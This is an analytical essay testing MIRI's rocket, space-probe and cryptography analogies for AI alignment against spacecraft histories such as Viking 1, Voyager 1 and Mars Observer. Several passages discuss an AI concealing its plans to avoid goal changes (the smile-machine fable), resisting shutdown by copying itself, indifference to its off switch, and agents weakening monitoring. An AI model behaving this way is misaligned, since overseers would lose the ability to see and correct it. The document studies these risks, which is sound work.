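# Space probe, rocket and cryptography analogies for getting AI alignment right the first time

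## What the analogies were meant to show

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is very capable. Since 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have argued that alignment is hard by comparing it with launching space probes, building and aiming rockets, and designing cryptosystems, which keep messages secret from people trying to read them. Yudkowsky (2016) made the comparison most briefly on a slide in *AI Alignment*, a talk he gave at Stanford University on 5 May that year, where he told researchers to treat alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe".

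Each word of the phrase stands for a reason he had just given. Rockets are difficult because huge stresses break things that hold up in normal engineering. Space probes are difficult because a probe that goes wrong may be too high up to reach. He wrote that alignment is only "sort of" like cryptography. The similarity is that an AI searching intelligently for ways to meet its goal may settle on unusual ones that don't fit its designers' picture of how it will behave. In the abridged transcript published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he explained that a codebreaker is an adversary from the start, whereas an AI becomes one only if something has already gone wrong. He added that a well-designed AI should never search for ways around its safeguards, even if its designers expect the search to find nothing.

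The advice on the slide was to take the problem seriously, expect it to be hard, avoid trying to solve all of it at once, start thinking now, and state ideas precisely enough for others to attack them. Yudkowsky argued for starting early because theory advances slowly. He said that when a textbook prints an equation and then a slightly modified version with a citation from ten years later, the modification took ten years. He would have been ecstatic to hear that AI was eighty years away.

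Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, gave the fullest prose version of the analogies a year later in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google. He said his main reason for thinking alignment was hard was his experience of working on it, and he offered the analogies as additional, structural reasons.

Soares compared rockets with airplanes. Both depend on materials science and aerodynamics, but a rocket is much more likely to blow up than an airplane is to crash. A rocket goes through a wider range of temperatures and pressures more quickly, and carries more explosive material, so a small defect is more likely to destroy it. He expected general AI to differ from narrow AI in the same way. Once a system models how its operators' beliefs affect what it can achieve, and how its own actions affect those beliefs, small inaccuracies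 in its design can do more damage, and deception becomes a possible failure.

He contrasted space probes with ordinary phone apps. NASA, he said, will have three independent teams write the same software to the same specification, then fly all three programs and let them vote. Nobody does this for a new version of WhatsApp, because an app is easier to roll back than a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs the update all work.

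Soares's third comparison was with computer security, where an attacker may find a dozen flaws, each harmless alone, and combine them to break in. He said that alignment research should prevent an AI from becoming an attacker, because trying to outwit an arbitrarily intelligent one would fail. He wanted to carry over the attacker's search for solutions. His example was an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. The program ignored the capacitor on the chip and instead used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a radio, picking up an oscillating signal from the test device and playing it back. No one was attacking anything, and the program was not clever. This is better evidence than the resemblance to burglars and hackers, because it is a direct observation of what a search does when its designers have considered only some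 of the possible solutions.

Soares concluded from this that researchers should do the groundwork as early as possible, with the rigour they would bring to a "security-critical rocket-launched space probe". He also concluded that much of the early work was to formalize ideas so that others could criticize them.

### First tries and repairs

Most engineering advances by trying a design, seeing it fail, and trying again. MIRI argues that this stops at the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if misaligned, because a failure there would leave no chance for a second attempt. In 2016 Yudkowsky said only that "you may have only one shot". The phrase "first critical try" is central to MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky concedes there that developers can gather all sorts of information beforehand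 from less powerful systems, whose failures kill nobody. Tests and deployments of those systems are the earlier trials, and transfer is the extent to which their lessons still hold at the first critical try.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that a critical try is worrying when failure would be both final and reasonably likely. Sipping from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try, since a drinker who is poisoned learns nothing useful from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, generally by practising where the stakes are lower until they can be confident. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the lessons of such practice would carry over to the critical try. When Yudkowsky restated his case in 2026 in *Irretrievability;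 or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he denied ever having meant that pure theory could replace such practice.

A failure is also less final if people can still repair the system while it runs. The correction channel is whatever lets them do so, such as the radio link to a probe or the retraining and shutdown of an AI. Yudkowsky addressed this channel when he told the Stanford audience that space probes are supposed to accept software updates, and that the probe is lost when something breaks in a way that stops the updates from arriving.

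His own worked example of a correction channel was an off switch, and it also shows what he and Soares hoped to gain from formalizing. Suppose an AI scores its actions with one function, N, while the button is off, and with another, S, which rewards being suspended, once the button is on. If either state promises a higher score, the AI has a reason to prevent the button press or to provoke it. An obvious remedy is to add a constant to S that makes up the difference:

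θ = max E[N] − max E[S]

Here max E is the best expected score that any available action offers. Adding θ makes the AI expect the same score whether or not someone presses the button, but it also makes the AI behave as if the probability of a press were zero. The AI has no reason to protect or resist the button, so it will readily approve an update that deletes the button as dead code, or build a helper program that ignores it. Making the AI indifferent to its off switch therefore doesn't solve the problem. This is easy to miss in conversation, but the equation let other people see it without building the AI.

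### The smile machine and the question of speed

In his talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) used a fable to argue that iteration can mislead. He said it was not meant as the most likely outcome, and according to the talk's notes, he based it on a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, which it does at first by making the people around it happier. When they make it more capable, it finds the option of giving people heroin. They add a penalty for administering drugs, and all seems well. After further improvements, it finds that it could alter brains to release extreme amounts of their own opiates. It can now also predict that the programmers would rewrite its goal if they saw this coming, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. Then its abilities increase sharply, either because it has begun to improve its own code or because Google buys the company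 and adds 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI programs. It works out how to build its own molecular machinery, and by then nobody can stop it.

The programmers in this story iterate many times, and some of their fixes work. They see the heroin plan and block it. The block fails later because the best remaining plan falls just outside their definition of what they banned, a pattern Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy. He compared the programmers' good record to drawing balls from a barrel. The statistics are sound for that barrel, but they may not hold for a more capable AI, which amounts to a different barrel.

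It is less clear than the ending suggests how far the argument depends on the leap in capability. Yudkowsky's slides tie the difficulties to three assumptions: AI can reach human-level capability, it can surpass that level, and the gain can be rapid. Under "rapid gain" he wrote that people who doubt an AI could solve protein folding quickly will not expect to "suddenly wake up and find it's too late to edit utilities", that is, to change its goals. The scenario with no warning therefore requires capability to rise too fast for developers to study and fix the system along the way. Soares likewise made large and rapid gains one of his four propositions. He used the same example, in which a big company buys a promising start-up and supplies the hardware, so that problems that looked a decade off need solving within a year.

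But Yudkowsky also told his audience that rapid gain, though the most controversial part, was "not necessarily" what most of the disasters relied on. The fable partly supports this, since the concealment begins during ordinary upgrades, before the leap. Slower progress would give the programmers more months to notice it, but that helps only if they have some way to see past the reassuring behaviour. Slower progress would, however, remove the abrupt loss of control at the end, and with it much of the likeness to a probe that is on the launch pad one day and out of reach the next.

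Solving protein folding has turned out to be a poor warning sign of dangerous AI. AlphaFold 2, a program that only predicts protein structures, made the breakthrough without a surge in general ability. MIRI draws a different lesson from the same program, using it to answer critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. Both readings are fair, since AlphaFold 2 showed that a machine could do the task and that this ability alone did not make it dangerous.

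### Two rockets, and how to test an analogy

Readers often confuse two rocket analogies that support different advice. The one from 2016 and 2017 is about stress. Rockets blow up because they operate under conditions that ordinary machines never meet. *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue Yudkowsky published in 2018, is about trajectory. Its characters want to reach the Moon but lack the theory to work out where to point the rocket. Wide margins and many test firings might be a reasonable response to stress, but a sturdier engine does little to help someone who does not understand orbits. A record of exploding engines is therefore evidence about the stress analogy, but it is almost no evidence about whether theory has to come first.

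The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogy as having a source, the familiar case, and a target, the case in question. The two are alike in some respects and the source has a further feature, so the arguer infers that the target has it too. Counting the similarities does not show whether the inference is good. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so.

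The philosopher Paul Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source between the shared feature and the result, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. For these analogies, that means naming the shared feature and then asking whether it would produce the same result in an AI.

Some faults in a space probe are permanent because it is too far away for its builders to reach. Anyone who can get to the power supply can reach an AI running in a data centre, so something other than distance would have to prevent correction. Soares suggested that the AI might copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it safe. This makes the AI case harder in one respect, since probes do not resist repair. The analogy shows only how bad things would be if an AI blocked correction. Whether an AI would be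 able and disposed to do so is the point critics most doubt, and it needs a separate argument.

The stress analogy fits more loosely. Engineers can measure the pressure in a combustion chamber and know what a given alloy will bear. They have no comparable way to measure what greater capability does to an AI's design, so the analogy gives reason to expect new failures but does not indicate how many or how bad. The cryptography analogy, which Yudkowsky hedged, fits best, at least where it concerns search. A codebreaker and an optimizing program both search huge numbers of possibilities for the few that work, and both are apt to find ones that the designer never considered. This similarity does not depend on motive, which differs between the two.

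The stronger the conclusion, the closer the analogy has to be. Darwin said he used the breeding of domestic animals only to show that natural selection was worth investigating, and a modest likeness is enough for that. "Take alignment seriously" is a similarly modest conclusion, but "We will fail on the first try" is a far stronger claim and needs far more support. Analogies can also guide a whole field's research, well or badly. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for harmonic patterns in the light they gave off, but quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. Yudkowsky and Soares also used their analogies to guide research, drawing from them a view of what researchers should work on and when.

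To compare rockets, ciphers and armies with AI on equal terms, it helps to put the same questions to every case.

- **Can it be repaired after launch?** This is about the correction channel: what people can still fix, and which faults would disable the means of fixing.
- **Do tests resemble use?** This is about transfer. A design may pass every trial and fail because the real conditions differed in a way that nobody thought to reproduce.
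- **Who survives to try again?** A space agency outlives a lost probe and can build the next one differently, so even a mission with no second chance can teach the field something. In the scenario MIRI describes, everybody on Earth is dead after the failure.

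## The Viking 1 lander and repairs made to probes in flight

Engineers can sometimes repair a space probe after launch, though people who retell the space-probe analogy often say they can't. Soares did not make that claim. He argued that repair depends on a working correction channel, and concluded that some parts of a smarter-than-human AI "have to work perfectly on the first real deployment". On this view, developers could survive many faults in an AI, provided that none is in the machinery for correcting the others. How reassuring this is depends on how that machinery fails, and the best-known example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars.

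### How NASA lost Viking 1

Viking 1 landed on 20 July 1976 for a mission planned to last 90 days. Six years later it was still photographing its surroundings, recording the weather and transmitting to Earth about once a week. It was the last of the four Viking craft still working, and NASA hoped to run it until 1994. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how NASA lost contact with it.

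The radio link had become fragile well before the mission ended. One of the lander's two command receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, which has a narrow beam and must point at Earth. A stored program steered the antenna, so messages in both directions depended on that program. The orbiter could no longer relay the lander's data, because controllers had switched off its transmitters in August 1980.

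Engineers worried about losing the second receiver too, and in January 1982 they sent the lander a safeguard. If eight scheduled transmissions (about two months) went by without a signal from Earth, the lander would start transmitting unprompted. NASA had to waive its rule that controllers must be able to switch a spacecraft's transmitter on and off by command. The safeguard covered the failure they expected, a dead receiver, but it couldn't help if the antenna was pointing the wrong way, because the automatic transmissions would use the same antenna, aimed by the same program.

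Meanwhile the batteries were wearing out. By January 1982 three of the four had lost much of their capacity. Engineers revived them by discharging them deeply, but one battery lost 80 per cent of its regained capacity within four months. Specialists who met in August recommended, among other changes, discharging the batteries to a known voltage rather than for a fixed time. On 19 November 1982 a ground station in Australia sent the lander a command sequence to make this change, but the lander's next expected transmission never arrived.

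For the first few days the team suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. By 26 November they had found that the new battery settings had overwritten the antenna-pointing data in the computer's memory, so the lander was using battery settings to point its antenna.

Mudgway does not explain how the mistake got through. *Satellite Hindsight No3*, an amateur-radio newsletter by GM4IHJ (1995), attributes the mistake to an out-of-date chart of the lander's memory but cites no source. The routine checks that Mudgway describes would probably have missed it anyway. Before each transmission, staff confirmed that the commands loaded at the station matched those the project had sent. This could catch typing errors, but not a correctly typed command that wrote to the wrong place in memory. The project had also been losing experienced people for years, and by mid-1980 fewer than 30 remained in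 flight operations and data processing.

The recovery effort lasted more than three months. Engineers put the battery numbers into an old simulation of the lander to work out where the antenna would be pointing and when it might sweep past Earth by chance. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, eight times the power planned for an ordinary session that September, hoping the signal would reach the lander through the antenna's side lobes, where it is weakly sensitive outside its main beam. On 9 December they discovered that they had left a required sequence out of three sets of commands, which made all three useless.

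In January they paused to rethink. They thought the simulation might be wrong about the antenna, or the lander's computer might have switched off as well. Their new plan required at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, but station staff could load no more than 24 by hand, at two minutes each, so the team wrote software to load them automatically. One series in February contained 312 commands. Another told the lander to drive its antenna to the end of its travel, so that the computer's record of the antenna's position would be correct again, and then to turn it towards Earth. The team heard nothing from the lander, and NASA gave up in March, although *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, announced a last attempt to listen on 5 May.

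Yudkowsky retold the story in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He dates the update to 11 November and says the antenna lost contact with the orbiter rather than Earth, but neither error affects his argument. He calls the probe's inaccessibility a deep problem and software updates a relatively shallow solution to it. An airplane's wings hold it up but don't make it weightless, so it falls if they stop working. Similarly, a fault in the update machinery puts engineers back where they would have been without it. Software updates also can't fix many other faults, such as the suspected explosion in the Mars Observer's fuel lines.

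Mudgway's record supports this conclusion and adds a detail that Yudkowsky leaves out: it took two failures to cut the lander off. The lander also had a low-gain antenna, which could receive signals without such careful aiming. While the first receiver worked, controllers could probably have used this antenna to undo a botched update. After that receiver failed, a single mistake was enough to cut off contact. It was still sensible to continue the mission, since a lander with only one way to receive commands was worth having. The tradeoff would be very different for anyone deciding whether to keep running a dangerous AI after losing a backup means of control.

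The record also shows how valuable the command channel was. Viking 1 lasted about 25 times as long as planned, and as late as September 1982 a session for which controllers had scheduled battery commands went well. The claim that "repair eases inaccessibility without removing it" is true whether a channel fails once in ten updates or once in ten thousand, and the loss of one lander isn't enough evidence to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

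Like Viking 1, NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter was damaged by an update from Earth, the same means used to repair probes in flight. Mission staff sent the update in June 2006, and it contained a mistake that set off a chain of events that drained the craft's power. NASA lost contact that November. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, the review board found that staff had followed standard procedures, but that the procedures were not good enough to catch the error.

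### Pathfinder, Galileo and Voyager 1

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began resetting itself. Each reset ended the day's planned work but did not destroy the data already collected. The cause was a priority inversion, in which an unimportant task holds up an urgent one.

Pathfinder's computer ran the highest-priority task that was ready. Occasionally, a low-priority task that handled weather data locked a shared resource, and medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. A high-priority task that distributed data then needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which had to wait for the medium-priority tasks. When the next cycle began, another task detected that the distribution was unfinished and reset the computer. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, traced the lock to "select()", a function in the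 commercial operating system his team had bought.

JPL's engineers fixed the fault by changing a default setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of any more urgent task waiting for it. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999), in Dr. Dobb's, recounts that they reproduced the fault on a duplicate system in their laboratory before sending the change to Mars. Pathfinder carried two copies of its control software. The team could replace either from Earth, but deliberately kept one of the originals so that they always had a clean copy to restart from. Reeves told the magazine that building in the ability to change the software was standard procedure, partly because programmers often can't finish the software before launch.

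David Wilner, whose company supplied the operating system, said that one or two of these resets had occurred in testing before launch. Nobody could reproduce them, and the engineers had blamed the hardware. The correction channel thus let engineers save the mission from a fault that had been dismissed in testing.

Galileo had a mechanical failure in 1991, when its main antenna stuck partly open on the way to Jupiter. The antenna was 16 feet across and built like an umbrella. According to Spaceflight Now's *The Galileo trials*, a motor was supposed to push 18 ribs outwards from a central mast, and engineers had tested this on Earth years before. None of the commands they sent to the spacecraft freed the antenna.

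But Galileo had been communicating with Earth since launch through two small low-gain antennas, as JPL's *Galileo Antenna Deployment Problem Under Analysis* noted at the time. Engineers found a way to run the mission at these antennas' much lower data rate. Galileo would record its pictures on tape, and its reprogrammed computers would compress and edit them before sending them slowly to Earth.

This made the tape recorder indispensable, and in October 1995, weeks before Galileo reached Jupiter, the recorder broke down. The project manager, William O'Neil, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that if the breakdown proved permanent, his team would need to invent another way of getting images back. The team got the recorder working again but stopped using one stretch of tape as a precaution. JPL's *Galileo on Track After Tape Recorder Recovery* reported that this stretch held a picture of Jupiter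 taken on the approach. Galileo's engineers had worked around the stuck antenna rather than repairing it, and the workaround depended on a recorder that could also fail.

Voyager 1 was more than 15 billion miles away when it stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. Controllers could tell that it was still receiving commands. In early March 2024 they sent a command meant to make the computer that packages the probe's data send back the contents of its memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* calls this command a "poke". The reply was not in the normal format, but an engineer at NASA's Deep Space Network, which runs the ground antennas, decoded it. It showed that about 3 per cent of the computer's memory was damaged, according to EEJournal.

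One of Voyager 1's memory chips had failed, and some of the software stored on it was lost. No other single space was large enough for the missing code, so the engineers divided it into sections, stored them in different places, adjusted them so that they would still work together, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They began with the code that packages engineering data, as JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes. They sent it on 18 April and learned that it had worked on 20 April, since a signal takes about 22½ hours each way. The code for science data was to follow over the next few weeks. JPL has since reported resolving another brief pause in Voyager 1's communications.

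### Why the repairs worked

In all three cases, the probe could still receive commands after the fault. Pathfinder could receive them again after restarting, Galileo had its small antennas, and Voyager 1 could receive them even while it was sending gibberish. These successes are therefore consistent with Soares's claim that repair is possible under exactly this condition. They don't show how often the condition holds. A probe that loses its command link rarely becomes the subject of a repair story, so a list of famous repairs leaves out most failures of that kind.

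The probes could also fail without being lost, which helped. Engineers often give a spacecraft a safe mode, in which it stops its planned work, maintains its power and radio, and waits for instructions. Pathfinder's resets were a nuisance, but they had a similar effect because they repeatedly returned the computer to a state that people understood. Voyager 1 coasted for five months while its engineers worked on the problem, and they lost data but not the spacecraft.

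Pathfinder's team had less time on landing day. Shortly before the probe entered the Martian atmosphere, it sent a message that looked as if it came from an older version of its software, which was still on board. NASA (2013) published an insider's account of what followed. The engineers had barely ten minutes to send a reboot command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive. The probe could not report which version it was running, and a needless reboot just before entry was itself a serious risk. The working radio link was of little use because events were moving about as fast as the signal. Rapid capability gain would put an AI's developers in the same position, whatever means of retraining they had.

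Engineers could diagnose faults much more easily when they had a duplicate of the spacecraft on the ground. Pathfinder's engineers had one, and so did Viking's in the early years. When the second Viking lander's battery charger ignored a command on the way to Mars in 1975, specialists investigated with a "test lander" at the factory in Denver, according to a NASA history reproduced by Solar Views. In 1982 the team trying to find Viking 1's antenna had to depend on the old simulation, and they came to doubt its results. Voyager's engineers made their breakthrough using data from the probe's own memory.

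Finally, none of these machines had any tendency to resist repair. Voyager 1 did not hide its damaged memory, and Pathfinder did not behave well in the laboratory so that it could keep its settings on Mars. None of the accounts mentions this, because engineers take it for granted.

### Correcting an AI

If the only danger is an accident, an AI in a data centre is far easier to correct than a probe. Developers often retrain and replace their models, and they can keep every earlier version, as Pathfinder's team kept its original software. They can also test as many exact copies as they like, which is better than testing on any twin NASA has built. If a developer overwrote something vital, as Viking's controllers did, the usual remedy would be to restore an earlier version.

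This is a strong point for critics of the analogy, and it holds despite Yudkowsky's image of the wings. He contrasts Viking with a car, which a mechanic can walk over to and fix, but today's AI systems are more like the car.

Soares answered that an AI might put itself out of reach, even without any fear of death, because being shut down would lower the score it is trying to raise. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch milk takes the safer of two roads because it can't bring back milk if it is wrecked. A more capable system would find more ways to keep running. If it copied itself to other computers, restoring yesterday's version in the data centre would leave those copies running.

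Soares said that designers would have to build such a system so that it did not look for ways around a shutdown, not that people could never shut it down. He set three conditions for a good suspend button. The operator must be able to switch the system between normal operation and suspension. The system must have no incentive to control which mode it is in. If its ordinary activity might accidentally damage the button, it must have an incentive to prevent that.

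Viking 1 met the second condition without anyone trying, since it had no incentives. It lacked the third kind of protection because nothing on board blocked an update that would destroy the lander's ability to receive another. The indifferent AI that Soares and Yudkowsky analysed has the same defect, since it would let someone delete its off switch as dead code. Viking is therefore a good model of an AI that is indifferent to whether people can correct it, but a poor model of one that resists correction. A nearby engineer and a stock of old versions also help most with the indifferent kind.

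Repairing a probe takes one link to show operators that something is wrong and another to carry the fix. Deception by an AI would attack the first link. Voyager 1's team could still send commands, and they saw at once that the data coming back made no sense. In Yudkowsky's fable of the smile machine, the programmers could have rewritten the AI's goal on any working day, but its behaviour gave them no reason to. An AI that seems fine is in this respect harder to fix than a spacecraft that has obviously broken. Frequent retraining helps little in that situation, because developers can only train away the faults they know about.

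The main question is whether real systems would behave this way, and the history of spaceflight can't answer it. Soares's argument assumes an AI that chooses actions by their expected results and understands how being shut down would affect those results. Critics can reasonably doubt that training produces anything so single-minded, although some AI agents did weaken their developers' monitoring in 2026. Critics can also point to the many times that developers have retrained a model without it resisting. That record is good evidence about those models but weaker evidence about a system that could resist successfully, since a model with no chance of preventing its retraining would have had little reason to try.

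## The Mars Observer and the limits of testing on the ground

The less engineers can repair after launch, the more they depend on testing beforehand. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses Mars Observer to show that testing may not be enough. The NASA orbiter fell silent in August 1993, just before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.

### Fourteen minutes without a signal

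NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992, 17 years after its previous launch to Mars. Yudkowsky puts the cost at $813 million, while Nave, in *Mars Observer*, puts it at $900 million. The flight took 11 months and went fairly smoothly. On 21 August 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, its computer began pressurizing the propellant tanks so the main engines could fire. This involved setting off small explosive charges to open valves. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the probe first switched off its transmitter to protect the tubes from the shock. Controllers expected 14 minutes of silence but never heard from the probe again.

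The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure, so it worked by elimination. It considered about 60 possible failures and set aside any that could only have happened during those 14 minutes by coincidence. The board found no conclusive evidence, but judged that the most likely cause was a leak inside the propulsion system.

The engines burned a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact. Each had its own tank, but a single supply of helium pressurized both tanks through shared pipes. One-way valves were meant to keep the oxidizer out of those pipes. The board thought that some oxidizer seeped past them during the flight and condensed in the coldest part of the pipework. The probe opened the helium supply to the oxidizer tank first, and to the fuel tank five minutes later. The helium flowing toward the fuel tank would have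 swept the stray oxidizer into the fuel line, where it could have ignited and burst the thin titanium tube. Escaping helium would then have set the probe spinning, leaving it unable to charge its batteries or receive commands.

After the loss, JPL tested identical check valves. From the results, the board estimated that one or two grams of oxidizer could have got through in 11 months even if neither valve was faulty. It calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be dangerous. An Air Force laboratory then mixed the two propellants in similar pipework 12 times. Ten tests produced only slight warming. In another, the pressure bulged a steel tube and would probably have burst a titanium one. In the remaining test, one sensor recorded a spike that the other instruments could not confirm. There is therefore good evidence for the leak, but less for the explosion. Yudkowsky says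 the explosion came when the engine restarted, whereas the board's explanation places it during pressurization, nearly three days before the engine was due to fire.

### Why nobody tested for the leak

Engineers had accepted the check valves "by similarity", because valves of the same kind had worked on Earth satellites, where the pipes stay warm and helium regularly flushes them out. The original plan for Mars Observer was fairly similar, since the probe would have pressurized its tanks five days after launch. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the probe was approaching Mars, so the valves had to hold for 11 months in the cold instead of the planned five days near Earth.

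The managers had a good reason to pressurize late. On the Viking missions, small amounts of leaked propellant had reacted to form salts, which could stop a pressure regulator from sealing. The delay would leave less time for this to happen. The lesson from Viking was correct, but applying it meant using the valves in conditions where nobody had seen them work. Yudkowsky doesn't mention this decision, although it is better evidence for his view than the leak itself, because experience with earlier probes probably helped to cause the loss.

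He argues that no ground test could have reproduced the exact conditions. Engineers could spin a probe in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, but they could not give it 11 months of weightlessness. This is true, but they didn't need to reproduce every condition to find the leak. JPL found it on a laboratory bench, in ordinary gravity, with no more than about 300 hours of testing. NASA could have run the same test before launch for very little money. Nobody did, because the valves had a good record and nobody had asked whether that record applied to the new plan.

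Yudkowsky lists five advantages NASA had. It had learned from earlier probes and tested under conditions meant to resemble space. It knew the relevant laws of physics and had a good quantitative grasp of the fairly simple processes involved. It also put its usual intensive effort into working out what might go wrong. He concludes that these advantages helped but were not enough, even together. He adds that statistical guarantees from testing hold only if the tests sample the same conditions as actual use, which is why aerospace engineers don't claim to have such guarantees.

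The board was less impressed by NASA's effort than Yudkowsky is. It found that no independent team had checked the software, that the laboratory for simulating faults was not ready in time to help with the design, and that nobody had confirmed that the assembled pressurization system was clean and working. NASA had ordered a slightly modified Earth satellite at a fixed price, and kept that arrangement as the number of changes grew. In September 1993, while searching for the lost probe, controllers tried to switch on a separate radio beacon on board, with help from radio astronomers in the United States and Britain. They had already ordered the probe into a safe mode that prevented the beacon from being switched on, and nobody realized this until the board was writing its report.

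Mars Observer is therefore weak evidence that the best possible preparation fails, and stronger evidence that a capable organization with a lot of money at stake can leave simple tests undone because the hardware seems familiar. The second point may matter more for AI, since AI companies also build each model on the last and have deadlines.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was. He expects the change from a weak AI to one capable of killing everyone to be far larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and he points out that NASA understood space far better than developers understand what goes on inside their models. Developers can test as many copies of a model as they like, but only in situations they can create, and nobody can safely create one in which the AI really could take over.

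### Three programs and a vote

Soares praised NASA for letting three independently written programs vote, but he named no mission, and the agency's best-known voting computers, those on the Space Shuttle, worked differently. During launch and landing, four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical copies of one program and compared their results. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. A fifth computer ran a backup program written by a different company, so the Shuttle had two independent programs rather than three, and the crew chose between them by pressing a button. Soares's description better fits N-version programming, which researchers first proposed in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

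The technique looks very powerful on paper. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail together, and with p as the chance that any one fails, the probability of that is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298

This is about 0.03 per cent, so the vote fails less than a thirtieth as often as a single program. The result depends heavily on the programs failing independently. If a tenth of each program's failures come from inputs that make all three fail, the vote fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as the formula predicts. If half of them do, it fails about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the two extra programs only halve the risk.

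Engineers took the idea of redundancy from hardware, where it works well because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, because software fails through mistakes in its design. Two programmers may well make the same mistake, especially if part of the problem is confusing.

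In 1986 Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

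The programmers were students and the experiment covered only one problem, so it can't show how strongly failures coincide in general. It does show that engineers can't assume programs fail independently just because separate teams wrote them. Voting may still be worthwhile, and later researchers have used the same data to argue that diverse programs can be a cost-effective way to improve reliability, but it is hard to know how much voting has helped. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To confirm that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, for instance, engineers would have to run them for billions of hours.

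Voting also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification that all the teams share. Mars Observer's check valves are a mechanical example. Two companies made them to different designs, and the engineers placed them in series so that the second would hold if the first broke. But both companies worked to the same performance specification, and neither design suited the mission. Both let oxidizer through in JPL's tests, so the second valve gave little protection against this shared flaw.

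The technique is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code reports that people have begun generating many programs from one specification. If the same model writes them all, they are likely to share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students. The same problem arises if developers use several AI systems to check another one. If the checkers learned from similar data and miss the same things, three approvals are little better evidence than one, so developers would need to measure how often the checkers are wrong on the same cases.

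### The record at Mars

After losing Mars Observer, NASA flew copies of its instruments on two other orbiters, Mars Global Surveyor and 2001 Mars Odyssey, as the Lunar and Planetary Laboratory's *Mars Observer* notes, and both missions succeeded. In 1996 NASA added the propellant leak to its files of engineering lessons, under the title *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks*. The main objection to treating space probes as a field with only one try is that the agency can learn from a lost probe and try again with another.

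The table covers launches aimed at Mars whose outcome was known by 2026. A launch is a full success only if every main orbiter and lander aboard did its job. This strict standard excludes Europe's launches of 2003 and 2016, which delivered working orbiters but lost their landers, and several Soviet missions that returned some data. The table leaves out probes that only passed Mars on the way elsewhere, and NASA's two small ESCAPADE orbiters, which launched in November 2025 and were not due to arrive until 2027.

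| Decade of launch | Launches, all agencies | Full successes | NASA launches | NASA full successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1970s | 11 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1980s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2000s | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2010s | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2020s | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

NASA's record with Mars missions got worse before it improved. Six of the eight missions it launched in the 1960s and 1970s succeeded, compared with two of five in the 1990s and all nine since.

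Two of the failures in the 1990s came within three months of each other. On 23 September 1999 Mars Climate Orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere because the contractor had supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric ones. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA set up to review the losses, called space missions a "one strike and you are out" activity. But the navigators had a warning during the flight, when they saw anomalies caused by the units error and did not trace their source. They were also too poorly prepared to use a last chance to correct the course.

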